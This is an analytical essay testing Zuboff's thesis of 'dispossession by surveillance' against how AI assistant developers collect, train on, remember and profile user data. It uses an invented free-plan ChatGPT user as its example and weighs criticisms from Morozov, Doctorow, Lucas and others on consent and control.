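# Do AI developers take control of users' choices by collecting their data? Zuboff's "dispossession by surveillance" applied to AI assistants

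## What developers record, and what "control" can mean

An AI assistant is a product in which a person converses with a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The best-known are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The companies that build and run them, the developers, keep records of what people type and do there. The question is whether developers also take control of users' choices by collecting those records, as the scholar Shoshana Zuboff has argued of firms that record behaviour in general. A yes or no would leave out too much, because developers use the same records in several ways, some of which never affect the person who supplied them, and because "control" can mean control over information or control over a decision. Someone who has lost control over their information may still have full control over their decisions.

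Many people are in this position. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 1.2 billion in early December 2026. The number of people is probably lower, because someone with several accounts, devices or browser cookies can be counted more than once. OpenAI's own study acknowledges this weakness, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Roughly one weekly user in twelve pays, so most are on a free plan.

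### What goes on record

Users provide most of the data a developer holds. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from other services that the user has connected to ChatGPT. A user who connects a phone's address book also sends OpenAI the details of people who have never used ChatGPT.

The product also automatically logs the date and time of each request, the user's internet address and the rough location it implies, the type of device, the features used, and the kinds of content viewed. On the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, OpenAI also logs which ads a person views or taps. Even timing is informative. To keep ads away from minors, OpenAI estimates whether an account holder is under 18, and its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the usual times of use and the general topics a person discusses among the signals.

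An assistant built into a phone or browser can collect more kinds of data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that, depending on permissions and settings, this can include call and message logs, installed apps, whatever is on the screen, Search and YouTube history, and the names of smart devices in the home.

Developers also get records about users from others. OpenAI receives information from advertisers, which may include what a user bought from them. Naidu (2025) noted in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Meta's revised terms cover what others tell its AI about a user.

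Finally, developers' systems generate new material about users that does not appear in the users' own messages. Google says it collects content that Gemini generates, including chat summaries and "personalised insights".

Rating a reply can give a developer more than the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user rates one reply, the whole conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training. When people who have turned off activity saving rate a reply from Google's assistant, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them.

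All of this concerns consumer products. Businesses sign different contracts, and OpenAI does not by default train on what their staff type.

### The mattress buyer

The example throughout is an invented user, an adult in the United States on ChatGPT's free plan. In the first week, at 3:10 a.m., she asks why she keeps waking up and whether she should see a doctor. In the second week, she pastes in her monthly expenses, asks where she could save, and mentions that she has about $400 to spare. In the third, she asks which mattress would suit a side sleeper with a stiff back. She gives the answer a thumbs up, sees a mattress ad below it, and taps the ad.

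OpenAI now has a record of both sides of three conversations, including the pasted budget. It also has the time of each conversation, her device, her approximate location, her thumbs up, and a record that she saw and tapped a mattress ad. If she buys from that advertiser, OpenAI may learn of the purchase too. The advertiser gets only total views and clicks, without her name or her chats.

No single item in that file is remarkable, but anyone who read the whole file would conclude that she sleeps badly, has little money and is about to spend some of it, even though she never described herself that way.

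### Four uses of the same record

Everybody expects a developer to use conversations to run the service. The developer passes each message to the model to get an answer, saves the conversation so that the user can return to it, and checks for fraud and abuse. Some of this is unavoidable, since the model has to receive a question to answer it. Google's terms give a rough measure of how long a developer needs to keep the question afterwards. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours and ordinary ones for 18 months by default.

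Training on conversations means using stored chats or ratings to adjust a model that all users share. The mattress buyer's thumbs up might shift that model very slightly towards the kind of answer she liked. Developers do not intend the model to learn facts about her. According to Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the company trains Gemini to find a user's licence plate number on request, but filters or obscures personal details so that the model does not learn the number itself. OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and then keeps them for five years.

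Memory is information about a user that the product stores and gives to the model in that user's later chats. It doesn't change the shared model, only the text the model receives with her next question. The $400 limit she mentioned only in week two can therefore shape the mattress advice she gets in week three. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources, and the product may save a detail that nobody asked it to keep. If she deletes the conversation about money, a memory saved from it can remain until she deletes that too.

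Profiling means inferring a person's traits, interests or intentions from behavioural data, the records of what that person says and does in the product. Its use in advertising matters most for the question of control. Meta (2025) announced that chats with its AI would help select content and ads from 16 December of that year. A person who chats about hiking may then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and ads for boots. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads, and has promised to tell users clearly if that changes.

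An assistant can show a mattress ad under an answer about mattresses without profiling the user. In the example in Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, a free user wants a mattress, and the current topic, a rough location and the type of device are enough to pick the ad. Profiling starts when the system also draws on information from earlier weeks, as OpenAI's does for users who have both ad personalisation and the use of past chats turned on. An ad in week three could then reflect a budget the user mentioned in week two.

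Personalisation means using memory or a profile to adapt answers or ads to one person. It is separate from training, though public argument tends to cover both with the phrase "they use my data". A person can contribute to training without ever getting a personalised answer, or have a detailed memory on file without contributing to training, because memory, training and ads each have their own settings, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

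### Three things a user may control

Control over disclosure is the power to decide whether to tell the assistant something. Control over later use is a say in what the developer and others do with that information. Control over one's choices is the power to decide for oneself what to buy, believe or do.

People often lose one of these kinds of control and keep the others, even when no computer is involved. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that she plans to sell her car, and the neighbour tells a dealer, who calls her. She chose to tell the neighbour but had no say in whether the dealer found out. She can still name her price or hang up, so the decision to sell remains hers.

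Now suppose that the neighbour also let slip that her rent is due on Friday, and the dealer waits until Thursday evening to make a low offer, which she takes. Her own choice is now in question, partly because of the leak. But the leak alone doesn't show that the dealer took the decision out of her hands. To say that, one would want to know that she would have refused the same offer on Monday, and perhaps also whether she minds, looking back.

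People can also lose control of their choices when nothing happens to their data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that an assistant could lead people into false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values. Some users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Their trouble came from letting the assistant write something that mattered to them and then not recognising themselves in it, rather than from anyone selling or leaking a record.

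That study helps clarify what losing control over a choice should mean. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, a person who follows advice loses nothing if she ends up acting on an accurate picture and her own values. Deference or a change in behaviour is therefore not a loss by itself, and the mattress buyer does not forfeit her choice just by buying what the assistant suggests. They mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, because a chat seldom reveals what the user did next. Even so, they found severe potential for any one kind of harm in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with higher rates in personal matters such as relationships.

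Developers also use the word "control". Under the heading "You're in Control", Meta lists settings for ads and feeds, the option of typing instead of speaking, and a light that shows when the microphone is on. OpenAI's advertising principles promise "choice and control", meaning that users can switch off ad personalisation and clear the data behind it. These options give users real control, but over what they disclose and how it is later used. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), addressed to marketers, is about users' own choices. It presents ChatGPT as a place "where decisions take shape", where people explain what they want, what matters to them and what constraints they face, and ChatGPT can help them frame the decision and set the criteria. This does not show that OpenAI or its advertisers steer those choices, and OpenAI firmly maintains that ads have no influence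 on the answers, but if they did steer them, the settings for ads and data would not reveal it.

The mattress buyer's control is mixed in this way. She typed every message herself, so her control over disclosure looks intact, though she disclosed the three things one at a time and may not have pictured them together. She has only partial control over later use. OpenAI does not place ads next to conversations about personal health, and states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people. Meta also leaves health out of its ad targeting. But OpenAI decides whether waking at three in the morning is a health matter or just a complaint about the night, and whether a question about a stiff back and a mattress is still a health matter two weeks later. She probably never learns what it decided.

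Her own choice is the hardest of the three to judge. She wanted a mattress before any ad appeared, and she could have ignored the ad. If she buys the advertised mattress, the purchase may end up in OpenAI's records alongside her $400 budget and the time of night. But no amount of recording could show what she would have bought if she had seen no ad and the assistant had not remembered her budget.

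## Zuboff's argument in four steps

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, argues that recording people and changing what they do are parts of one business, which she calls surveillance capitalism. She worked out the argument before ChatGPT existed, with Google and Facebook as her main cases. *Big other* (Zuboff, 2015) developed it through a close reading of two articles by Google's chief economist, Hal Varian. A year later, her essay *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism*, in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, described the process as "dispossession by surveillance". She published the book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in 2019 and condensed it in an article for the journal *New Labor Forum* (Zuboff, 2019). *Caveat Usor* later based the argument on a theory of rights to knowledge.

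Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Privacy gives people the right to decide what they disclose. Firms take that right for themselves by collecting data without asking.
2. Firms collect more than they need to improve the service. The rest is behavioural surplus.
3. Firms turn the surplus into predictions of what people will do, and sell these to other businesses.
4. The buyers profit most when people actually do what the sellers predicted, so the sellers begin to change behaviour as well as forecast it.

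### Step 1: taking the right to decide

Zuboff argues that privacy gives people a choice, because someone who has it can keep a thing to herself or tell everyone. In Zuboff's words, privacy rights "confer decision rights". She draws on Justice William O. Douglas of the US Supreme Court, who in a 1967 dissent described privacy as the individual's choice "to disclose or to reveal what he believes". She thinks the common complaint that privacy is eroding while companies grow more secretive misunderstands how privacy and secrecy are related.

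Zuboff argues that when a firm records people without asking, their choice passes to the firm rather than disappearing. The firm then decides what to record, how long to keep it and whom to tell, and it can hide all of this from the people concerned. A few companies now have most of the control that used to be spread among many people.

Zuboff's model case is Street View, which Google launched in 2007, photographing streets and homes without asking the residents. German authorities then discovered that some of the cars were also collecting data from private Wi-Fi networks. Google eventually paid $7 million to settle a case brought by 38 US states and the District of Columbia. According to Zuboff, the company's method is to move into undefended territory, continue until it meets resistance, and then fight in court or pay a fine that is small compared with the gain. The method works because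 public understanding and the law lag behind the technology.

In *Caveat Usor* Zuboff argues that privacy is an effect of epistemic rights, which are entitlements "to learning and to knowing", above all about one's own life. A person can only decide whether to share a fact about herself if the knowledge is hers first. Zuboff's leading example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish attorney who lost his home to foreclosure. Years after he resolved the matter, a Google search for his name still led to the notice. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour. Google's Eric Schmidt told shareholders that the court had struck the wrong balance between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. Zuboff replies that only one right was in dispute, the right to know about a person's past, and that the court had to decide how much of that right belonged to him and how much to Google.

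### Steps 2 and 3: surplus and predictions

Google's early history supplies most of the evidence for the next two steps. The company at first treated its logs of people's searches as a waste by-product, then realised it could use them to improve the search engine. According to Zuboff, users at that stage got back all the value they had created, in the form of better search, and Google had nothing left over to sell. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue. Until then, advertisers had chosen which search terms their ads appeared beside. Google now used its logs to work out which ads would interest which users. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* retells the book's account of a patent that Google filed in 2003 for generating information about users in order to target advertising. The raw material included search patterns, clicks, location and time spent on a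 page, all of which Google had previously used only to improve the service.

Zuboff calls such data behavioural surplus, meaning reserves beyond "what is required for product and service improvements". She credits its discovery for Google's revenue growth from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. The figures alone aren't enough to support this claim, because Google was also developing its advertising auction in those years, and Schmidt credited the auction with showing Google what business it was in.

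Things that people share willingly can also contain surplus. Zuboff mentions the exclamation marks in a post and the colour saturation of a photograph, which can help to predict behaviour, although nobody posts a photograph to reveal how they will behave. So a person may freely choose what to share without knowing what it reveals about her.

Prediction products are forecasts of what individuals or groups will do, made from the surplus. The simplest is a click-through rate, the chance that someone who sees an ad will click on it. An advertiser who buys based on that forecast gets its ad shown to likely customers, while Google keeps the data. Zuboff calls this a market in future behaviour and thinks advertisers were only its first customers. Jim Hackett, then head of the carmaker Ford, said in a 2018 podcast that the company already knew from its lending business what customers earned, where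 they worked and whether they were married, and described this as leverage.

She also rejects the saying that anyone who uses a free service is the product. In a passage of the book that The New Atlantis quotes, she describes users as the source of the raw material and the businesses that trade in the forecasts as the customers.

One of these forecasts is already close to step 4. A leaked Facebook document from 2018 described a service called "loyalty prediction", which identified people "at risk" of switching to another brand so that advertisers could reach them before they did. Advertisers would buy this forecast only to keep those people from switching.

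### Step 4: from forecasting behaviour to changing it

Zuboff attributes the last step to competition among firms to sell the best forecasts. To improve their forecasts, firms first need more data (economies of scale). Then they need more varied data (economies of scope), so they collect it in cars, kitchens and bedrooms as well as the web browser, and track how people's voices sound when they are upset as well as what they buy. Finally, they find that "the surest way to predict behavior is to intervene at its source", and she calls such intervention economies of action.

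Suppose a firm could name, with perfect accuracy, the twenty people in a town who will buy a certain mattress this week. The mattress company would pay very little for the list, since those people will buy anyway. It would pay much more for a way to persuade ten people who were not going to buy. A forecast helps the company choose whom to approach, but the extra sales come from changing people's minds. This makes Zuboff's step 4 more plausible than her talk of "certainty" does, although it also makes the step sound more like ordinary advertising.

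Zuboff's examples of economies of action include a BUY button that appears on a runner's phone as their endorphins rise, a phrase slipped into a Facebook news feed, and a car engine that stops working when an insurance payment is late. In Pokémon Go, a game in which players hunt for virtual creatures in real streets, restaurants and shops paid for the visits the game brought them. Facebook ran experiments on its users, one of which tried to get people to vote in the 2010 US midterm elections and another to make them feel happier or sadder. Zuboff also quotes people in the industry, including one who spoke of learning to write the music and then letting it "make them dance".

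Zuboff calls the resulting power instrumentarian. It requires no threats and does not depend on what people believe, only on getting them to act. In *The Surveillance Business*, a review in *New Left Review*, Lucas points out that Zuboff studied at Harvard with B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist, who wanted a science of conduct that made no appeal to inner life. She regards the technology companies as Skinner's heirs, and Lucas thinks she is at her strongest when she writes against Skinner.

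### What sets this apart from ordinary record-keeping

Doctors and banks also keep records about people, so Zuboff attaches conditions to her argument. Her charge of dispossession depends on these conditions as much as on the four steps.

One step in Zuboff's argument is that people have not consented to the collection of their data. In her 2019 article, she dismisses privacy policies and user agreements as meaningless. Her best example is the Nest thermostat, which belongs to Google's parent company. Two University of London scholars calculated that someone who bought one and joined its system of connected devices would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. A buyer who refused Nest's terms would lose the updates that keep the device reliable.

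Zuboff also argues that extraction takes from people without giving anything back. She contrasts this with Henry Ford, who paid his workers five dollars a day and needed a public that could afford his cars. The old industrial firms depended on ordinary people as workers and customers, and over time had to offer them something in return. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965. By the end of 2016, Google was worth more than twice as much as General Motors had been in 1965, but it had never employed more than 75,000 people.

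Moreover, the paying customers are advertisers, not the users who supply the data. Zuboff allows that users sometimes pay too, for a smart appliance or a digital assistant, but says that the product is then merely a host for collecting data. If neither a useful product nor a fair price counts as reciprocity, it is hard to say what would. Perhaps the most sensible reading is that she means dependence, so that a firm deals reciprocally with people if it would suffer for serving them badly.

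One of the conditions is what Zuboff calls "formal indifference". Google, she says, does not mind what its users say or do so long as it can capture it and turn it into data. The company still analyses the content in great detail. A search for a hospice and a search for a football score mean very different things to the people who type them, but that difference matters to the company only if it helps to predict something.

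Digital assistants were part of the dispute from the start. Varian had defended Google Now, a phone service meant to tell people things before they asked, by arguing that people share secrets with an assistant, as they do with a doctor or lawyer, because they get something in return. Zuboff answered in 2015 that doctors and lawyers depend on their clients' trust and face professional sanctions and the law, whereas Google faced nothing comparable. The legal part of that answer is now dated, since the EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and California passed a consumer privacy act in 2018.

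### Dispossession, from Marx to Harvey

Capitalism, as Karl Marx described it, needs some people who already own the means of production and others who own nothing but their labour. Marx traced the first capital to primitive accumulation, the seizure of land and natural resources that came before the market system and made it possible. Hannah Arendt, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, called this "the original sin of simple robbery" and argued that European capitalists repeated it abroad in the 1860s and 1870s because accumulation would otherwise have stalled.

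In *The New Imperialism*, the geographer David Harvey turned this into a general mechanism he called accumulation by dispossession. Things that were outside the market enter it at very low or no cost, and owners of idle capital seize them and use them to make a profit. Zuboff argues that Google followed this pattern. People's searches had been outside the market, and Google took them for nothing and used them to become profitable in 2002.

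She makes much of the colonial comparison. Early mapmakers wrote "heathens" or "infidels" across whole regions of North America, which made it easier to ignore the claims of the people who lived there. She thinks that "digital exhaust", the industry's term for logs of behaviour, makes users' claims easier to ignore in the same way, since nobody objects when someone else carries off their waste. Users, she writes, are "the native peoples now". Her comparison of the language is shrewd, but the losses are very different. People whom colonists drove off their land lost their homes and often their lives, while Google's users went on searching. Zuboff needs only the economic part of the history, in which somebody takes an asset without payment and turns it into capital.

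### What did users own before?

Even the economic part is open to objection. If I take your field, you no longer have it, but Lucas observes that one person's copy of data does not prevent another from having one. A record of behaviour is a representation, and having the record is not the same as having the behaviour. If someone spies on me and takes notes, the spy owns notes that I never had, and "my behaviour is still no less mine".

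Zuboff offers a reply in a later work, *Caveat Usor*, which distinguishes elemental rights, which people have under the conditions of human life, from juridical rights, which are written into law. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who noted that nobody has declared a right to breathe, because nobody has threatened it. On this view, the right to be forgotten existed before any court did, but it needed no law in a world without writing, where memories faded by themselves. The absence of a legal title to one's search history would then show only that nobody had needed one before.

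The reply meets part of the objection. If someone steams open a letter, copies it and reseals it, the owner still has the letter but has lost control over who reads it. A right to decide can be taken even when no object is, which is why Zuboff does better to talk about decision rights than about robbery. But a search log is unlike a letter because it did not exist until Google's machines made it. Nobody had the right to decide who could read it before then, so Google cannot have taken that right from anyone. It is more accurate to say that firms created a new kind of record and decided on their own who would control it. That is still a serious complaint, and it fits the Costeja González case well, but it concerns how a new right was allocated and does not require users to have been robbed.

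Lucas also objects to step 2. If Google uses the same log to improve search and to sell ads, improving search doesn't use up the data, so there is no surplus left over. Zuboff can reply that data become surplus when a firm uses them for some purpose other than the service. Lucas anticipates this reply and asks why she then also counts the Chinese government's social credit system, which has no commercial purpose. The answer has to be that any use outside the service is enough, commercial or not. Whether users have a grievance then depends on what the firm did with their records, and a large archive doesn't prove by itself that they have one.

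### Is it a new kind of capitalism?

In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, doubts that Zuboff has discovered anything other than capitalism. He traces her disappointment, noting that she was still praising Amazon, eBay and Apple in 2009 for giving people what they wanted on their own terms. Her first book, a study of computers in factories and offices, uses the word "capitalism" once, in a quotation from Max Weber. He adds that the Marxists of *Monthly Review* used the term "surveillance capitalism" before her, and more critically.

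Morozov's more important criticism is that Zuboff doesn't explain how the digital economy as a whole produces value, including the parts that have nothing to do with behavioural surplus. He grants that she shows thoroughly how firms that depend on advertising come to want ever more data. But without the broader account, he says, nobody can tell whether surveillance capitalism is worse than other ways of running an information business. He wants both the age of General Motors and the age of Google explained first as capitalism, in which companies seek profit and watch and influence people when it is profitable.

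Others have addressed the history behind Zuboff's argument. From Arse to Elbow's blog post *Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) ridicules the idea that laws once tied capitalism to people's needs. Lucas notes that in the 1970s, decades before web search existed, the conglomerate TRW collected data on tens of millions of American consumers and sold it to lenders.

Zuboff accepts that capitalists have always liked a compliant public, and that in this sense there is "nothing remarkable" in her findings. But she argues that the equipment is new, because no private company before had a worldwide network through which it could observe people continuously, learn from what it observed and act on it at once. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing has changed, but a weaker one to Morozov, who argues that the motive is ordinary and that companies with ordinary motives will use whatever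 equipment there is.

Zuboff insists that surveillance capitalism is an economic choice and that digital technology is easy to imagine without it, so her charge would not apply to a company that earned its revenue from subscriptions and diverted no data. If Morozov is right, such a company would still put pressure on its customers, though of a different kind. Neither view makes the four steps false, because a company could take over users' decisions by ordinary capitalist means.

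### From what people reveal to what they do

Zuboff uses the term "decision rights" both for rights over what people reveal (step 1) and for rights over what they do (step 4), which makes the argument look more continuous than it is. Justice Douglas was writing about disclosure. When Zuboff discusses behaviour modification in the 2019 article, she again accuses firms of "usurping decision rights", but there she means rights over conduct. *Caveat Usor* mentions both in one sentence, about a person's right to decide "the privacy of one’s experience and one’s future course of action".

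Zuboff acknowledges the transition from privacy to autonomy. After describing how firms disregard privacy, she writes, "Economies of action go further," and says that they take aim at autonomy itself. She also gives the right over conduct its own name, the right to the future tense. From Arse to Elbow quotes her explanation: "the idea that I can project myself into the future". For example, a woman uses this right when she resolves to put $400 aside for a deposit.

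People can lose their say over information and still make their own decisions, so Zuboff needs further premises. The firm or one of its customers must use the record on the person it describes. That use must make her act differently than she otherwise would have. The change must also bypass her judgement, because acting on good advice is not a loss of control.

The use of records is the easiest of these to establish, since a company's terms and advertising tools show much of it, and Zuboff's account of the commercial motive is convincing. Experiments on persuasion are needed to test whether conduct changes. To argue that a person's judgement is bypassed, Zuboff relies mainly on secrecy. She cites research in which the ability to think ahead protected people from persuasion more than anything else did, and argues that people cannot think ahead about an approach they don't know is coming. I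 find this the most persuasive link between the two rights, since the concealment that lets a firm collect data unasked also prevents people from noticing when someone uses the data on them. The link is weaker where there is less concealment, as with a labelled ad.

Her own examples differ in how much people know about what is being done to them. The driver whose engine won't start knows what has happened, because the insurer has simply removed an option, without prediction or persuasion. Players of Pokémon Go knew that they were chasing rewards but not, Zuboff says, that shops had paid to attract them. Only the people in Facebook's mood experiment didn't know that anyone was trying to influence them. All of these may be objectionable, for different reasons, but only the objections to hidden influence depend on the link Zuboff draws between secrecy and control.

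### Does Zuboff believe the advertisers?

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, attacked the claim that firms can change behaviour in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He agrees that they record far too much. But companies that sell advertising make their money by telling clients how well it works, and Doctorow thinks critics who repeat those claims have believed the companies' marketing. He argues that much of the apparent control is only skill at finding people who already wanted the product. In his view, the companies' real power over users comes from monopoly, because people who have no alternative must accept what they are offered.

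Doctorow's suspicion of sales talk applies to some of Zuboff's evidence. The 2019 article relies on interviews with data scientists about their own products, and on a research director at the consultancy Gartner who looked forward to "guaranteed outcomes". One of the boasts is modest, however, as the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain was pleased to move "just five percent of people". In *Caveat Usor* Zuboff describes a confidential 2017 document, written by two Facebook executives for advertisers in Australia and New Zealand, about detecting when young people felt "stressed" or "useless" and needed a boost to their confidence. Facebook denied targeting them in this way, but a former product manager wrote that such targeting was routine. The document is good evidence of what Facebook offered its customers, but it does not show that the targeting led any teenager to buy anything. Doctorow's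 suspicion applies much less to the voting and mood experiments, which Facebook's researchers published in scientific journals.

Lucas gives an independent reason to doubt that firms want total control. People have limited money to spend, so if an advertising company could guarantee one sale, it would have less to sell to the next advertiser. It does best with forecasts just good enough to keep several companies competing for the same customers. This counts against the most extreme version of step 4, in which prediction approaches certainty. It doesn't rule out a more moderate version, in which many small pushes each work on a few people.

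Zuboff had already answered the monopoly argument in the 2016 essay, where she called antitrust action against Google "a 20th century solution to a 20th century problem". She thought it still vitally important but not enough, because it would leave the business model alone. Five smaller Googles could each collect surplus and sell predictions. Her theory even suggests that breaking up the company might make matters worse, since competition between sellers of predictions drives them to change people's behaviour. But she also says that people cannot leave services they depend on for work, school and friendship, which is close to Doctorow's view. If people could leave, Doctorow expects that firms would have to treat them better, while Zuboff expects that the next firm would do the same thing unless the law forbade it.

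## The view that AI assistants continue the dispossession

Zuboff thinks her argument applies to AI as much as it did to Google. In an interview that El País published in December 2025, she called AI surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand", with new methods but "still based on theft". She had accused technology companies of theft before most people had talked to a chatbot. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* (2022), she described citizens as easy prey for "all who steal and hunt with human data" and concluded that a country can have surveillance capitalism or democracy, but not both.

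Zuboff wants to abolish the business of surveillance because she sees no tolerable version of it. Her essay *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (2026) compares it with child labour and slavery. Child labour is a slightly awkward precedent, because Britain began by regulating it, with Factory Acts that limited children's ages and hours in stages. The essay recalls a ceremony in Berlin in November 2019, where Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, gave Zuboff a prize and spoke of citizens with "rights and control over our own lives". Zuboff writes that von der Leyen "seemed to grasp her historical moment", but that by 2026 political leaders improvise from one crisis to the next. AI assistants could presumably survive abolition, since Zuboff objects to a way of making money and not to the technology.

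Zuboff's publisher, Profile Books, lists her next book without a title for 18 March 2027 and describes it as a call for new institutions, rights and laws. Other writers have worked out in more detail how her argument would apply to AI assistants.

According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in 2025, despite annual losses of $13.5 billion, because they expected exclusive access to the behavioural data of billions of people. If so, the AI boom is a "surveillance bubble". But the valuation alone doesn't establish that motive, since investors could have been counting on subscriptions, software sales to businesses, or AI doing the work of employees. Dans (2026), in *Surveillance Capitalism Gets Personal*, suggests more narrowly that big technology companies may be building personal assistants to restore the finely targeted advertising that once made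 them so much money.

The word "theft" fits some of the data used to build AI. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without telling the people in them. The word is harder to apply to the mattress buyer, who typed her own questions and pressed send. Anyone who thinks that assistants continue the dispossession has to explain why she wasn't giving her words away.

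### Why people tell assistants so much

One answer is that the product's design encourages people to talk. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (Olof-Ors and Smit, 2025) discusses anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as if they were human. Chatbots call themselves "I" and use affectionate language, and many users try to be polite to them even though they know they are talking to software.

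Olof-Ors and Smit think companies profit from this in four ways. People who feel they have a relationship with a chatbot tell it more intimate things, so the company gets better data. They also come to depend on it in more parts of their lives, which gives the company more chances to collect data. These two gains closely resemble Zuboff's economies of scale and scope. The friendly character also hides the company behind it. Finally, people who are attached to a character resent anyone who wants to change it, which makes the public less willing to support regulation.

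Their evidence for the last point is Replika, an app for friendship and romance with chatbots. When the company behind it removed explicit content in 2023, users who thought they had found a soulmate compared the change to a lobotomy. The episode shows that attached users will fight a change. But the company made this change, for commercial and safeguarding reasons, so here the attachment worked against the company.

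Olof-Ors and Smit argue mostly by analogy. They draw on research into how the internet affects concentration and memory and on studies of how lonely people humanise machines, and they acknowledge that it is too early to analyse reliably what AI does to the brain. They also cite a study by Gomes, Lopes and Nogueira, who found that talking to an online shop's chatbot raised customers' trust and influenced their intention to buy, though this is evidence about sales more than about disclosure.

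Olof-Ors and Smit go further and call the effect manipulation, which they define, following Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, as the intentional use of hidden influence on someone's decisions. On this definition, manipulation harms a person's ability to decide, even if she decides well. But the definition requires intention, which Olof-Ors and Smit infer largely from profit. They also cite Akbulut and colleagues, who note that some humanlike behaviour is a by-product of training on human conversation. A model may therefore sound warm even if nobody planned it. The weaker claim, that companies have little reason to remove a trait that benefits them, doesn't require intention.

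What people tell assistants supports the view better than how assistants are designed. In Zuboff's examples from social media, firms had to infer people's states of mind from traces such as exclamation marks. The mattress buyer told the assistant about her sleeplessness, budget and back pain, because assistants give better answers to people who explain themselves. Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at the University of Cambridge, argues that what people say in conversation, and how they say it, is "far more intimate than just records of online interactions".

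Zuboff's "formal indifference" fits an AI assistant badly, because an assistant that ignored what people meant would be useless. The surplus is also harder to find. The same $400 that makes the mattress advice useful would interest a lender, so nobody can sort the file into necessary records and spare ones.

Olof-Ors and Smit would remove avatars, personality traits and personal pronouns from chatbots, and would forbid companies to use messages or the chat interface for targeted advertising. The advertising ban would make sense even if they were wrong about why people confide in chatbots, because it limits how a company can use what people tell it, whatever their reasons for doing so. They also acknowledge that chatbots can bring tutoring and health advice to people who could not afford them, and that research might one day show that relationships with chatbots are as fulfilling as those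 between people.

### Consent that undermines later choices

The second answer is that the mattress buyer's agreement, even if she gave it freely, cannot do what consent is supposed to do. Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, start from medicine, where a patient agrees to a specific operation with foreseeable consequences and can usually withdraw consent. European data protection law similarly requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time.

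Pistilli and Trevelin argue that consent in AI first has a scope problem, because nobody can list what a model will later produce. A voice actor may allow a company to use recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model could also make that voice endorse a politician. People also cannot foresee what others will infer from what they share. Pistilli and Trevelin retell the story of how the American retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting baby advertisements, and later found out that she was pregnant. Letting the shop know what she bought was very different from choosing to tell it, or her father, about the pregnancy.

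Pistilli and Trevelin call the next difficulty the temporality problem. Once training has mixed one person's text with everyone else's, a developer cannot easily find and remove its influence. The model then changes through further training, and its output can become training data for other models, so the link between the original permission and the later uses grows weaker. Researchers have proposed partial remedies, such as dividing the training data into portions so that when someone withdraws permission, developers need to retrain only the part of the system that learned from that person's portion. France's data protection authority recommends that developers who still have their training data retrain models periodically to honour withdrawal requests, where the cost is proportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that such retraining works at scale, and it cannot recall text that a model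 has already produced.

Here AI assistants differ from the search engine in Zuboff's account. When Costeja González won his case, Google could stop showing the old notice to people who searched for his name. An AI developer can delete a chat and still be unable to undo what a shared model learned from it. How much this matters depends on what the model learned. If a user's thumbs up moved the model very slightly towards a certain style of answer, she has lost her say over a later use of her feedback, but nobody can identify any effect on her. The loss is serious if the model can reproduce a secret or imitate a voice.

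Pistilli and Trevelin's third difficulty, the autonomy trap, is the one that connects data with choices. It can be set out as an argument:

1. Consent matters because it is a way for people to govern their own lives.
2. Someone who consents to the use of her data in AI authorises systems that may later restrict her options, shape her choices or represent her to others.
3. She cannot fully appreciate this when she consents.
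4. So an act that was meant to express her self-determination helps to reduce it.

They describe three ways this could happen. A social network can use a person's data to decide what she sees and how her profile appears to others, which reinforces some sides of her identity and suppresses others. A lender can train an algorithm on financial histories and use it to sort people into risk classes, which affects their access to credit, housing or jobs. And a company can generate a copy of someone's voice or writing that expresses things the person would never say.

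The argument depends mostly on the third premise. People restrict their own futures whenever they sign a mortgage, and nobody thinks they have lost their autonomy if they understood the terms. The restriction is objectionable here because the person could not foresee it, so the trap depends on the scope problem.

The second premise is true of some uses and doubtful for others. A voice clone exists because a particular person gave her voice. But a lender's algorithm trained on a million histories will classify the next applicant in much the same way whether or not she contributed her own. Refusing would not have protected her, so it is misleading to say that her consent trapped her. More accurately, many people's agreements together build a system that later affects all of them and those who refused. This version is less paradoxical but in one way more troubling, since no individual can avoid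 the result by choosing carefully. It applies to training on conversations, while the original version applies to profiles and memories, which stay attached to one person.

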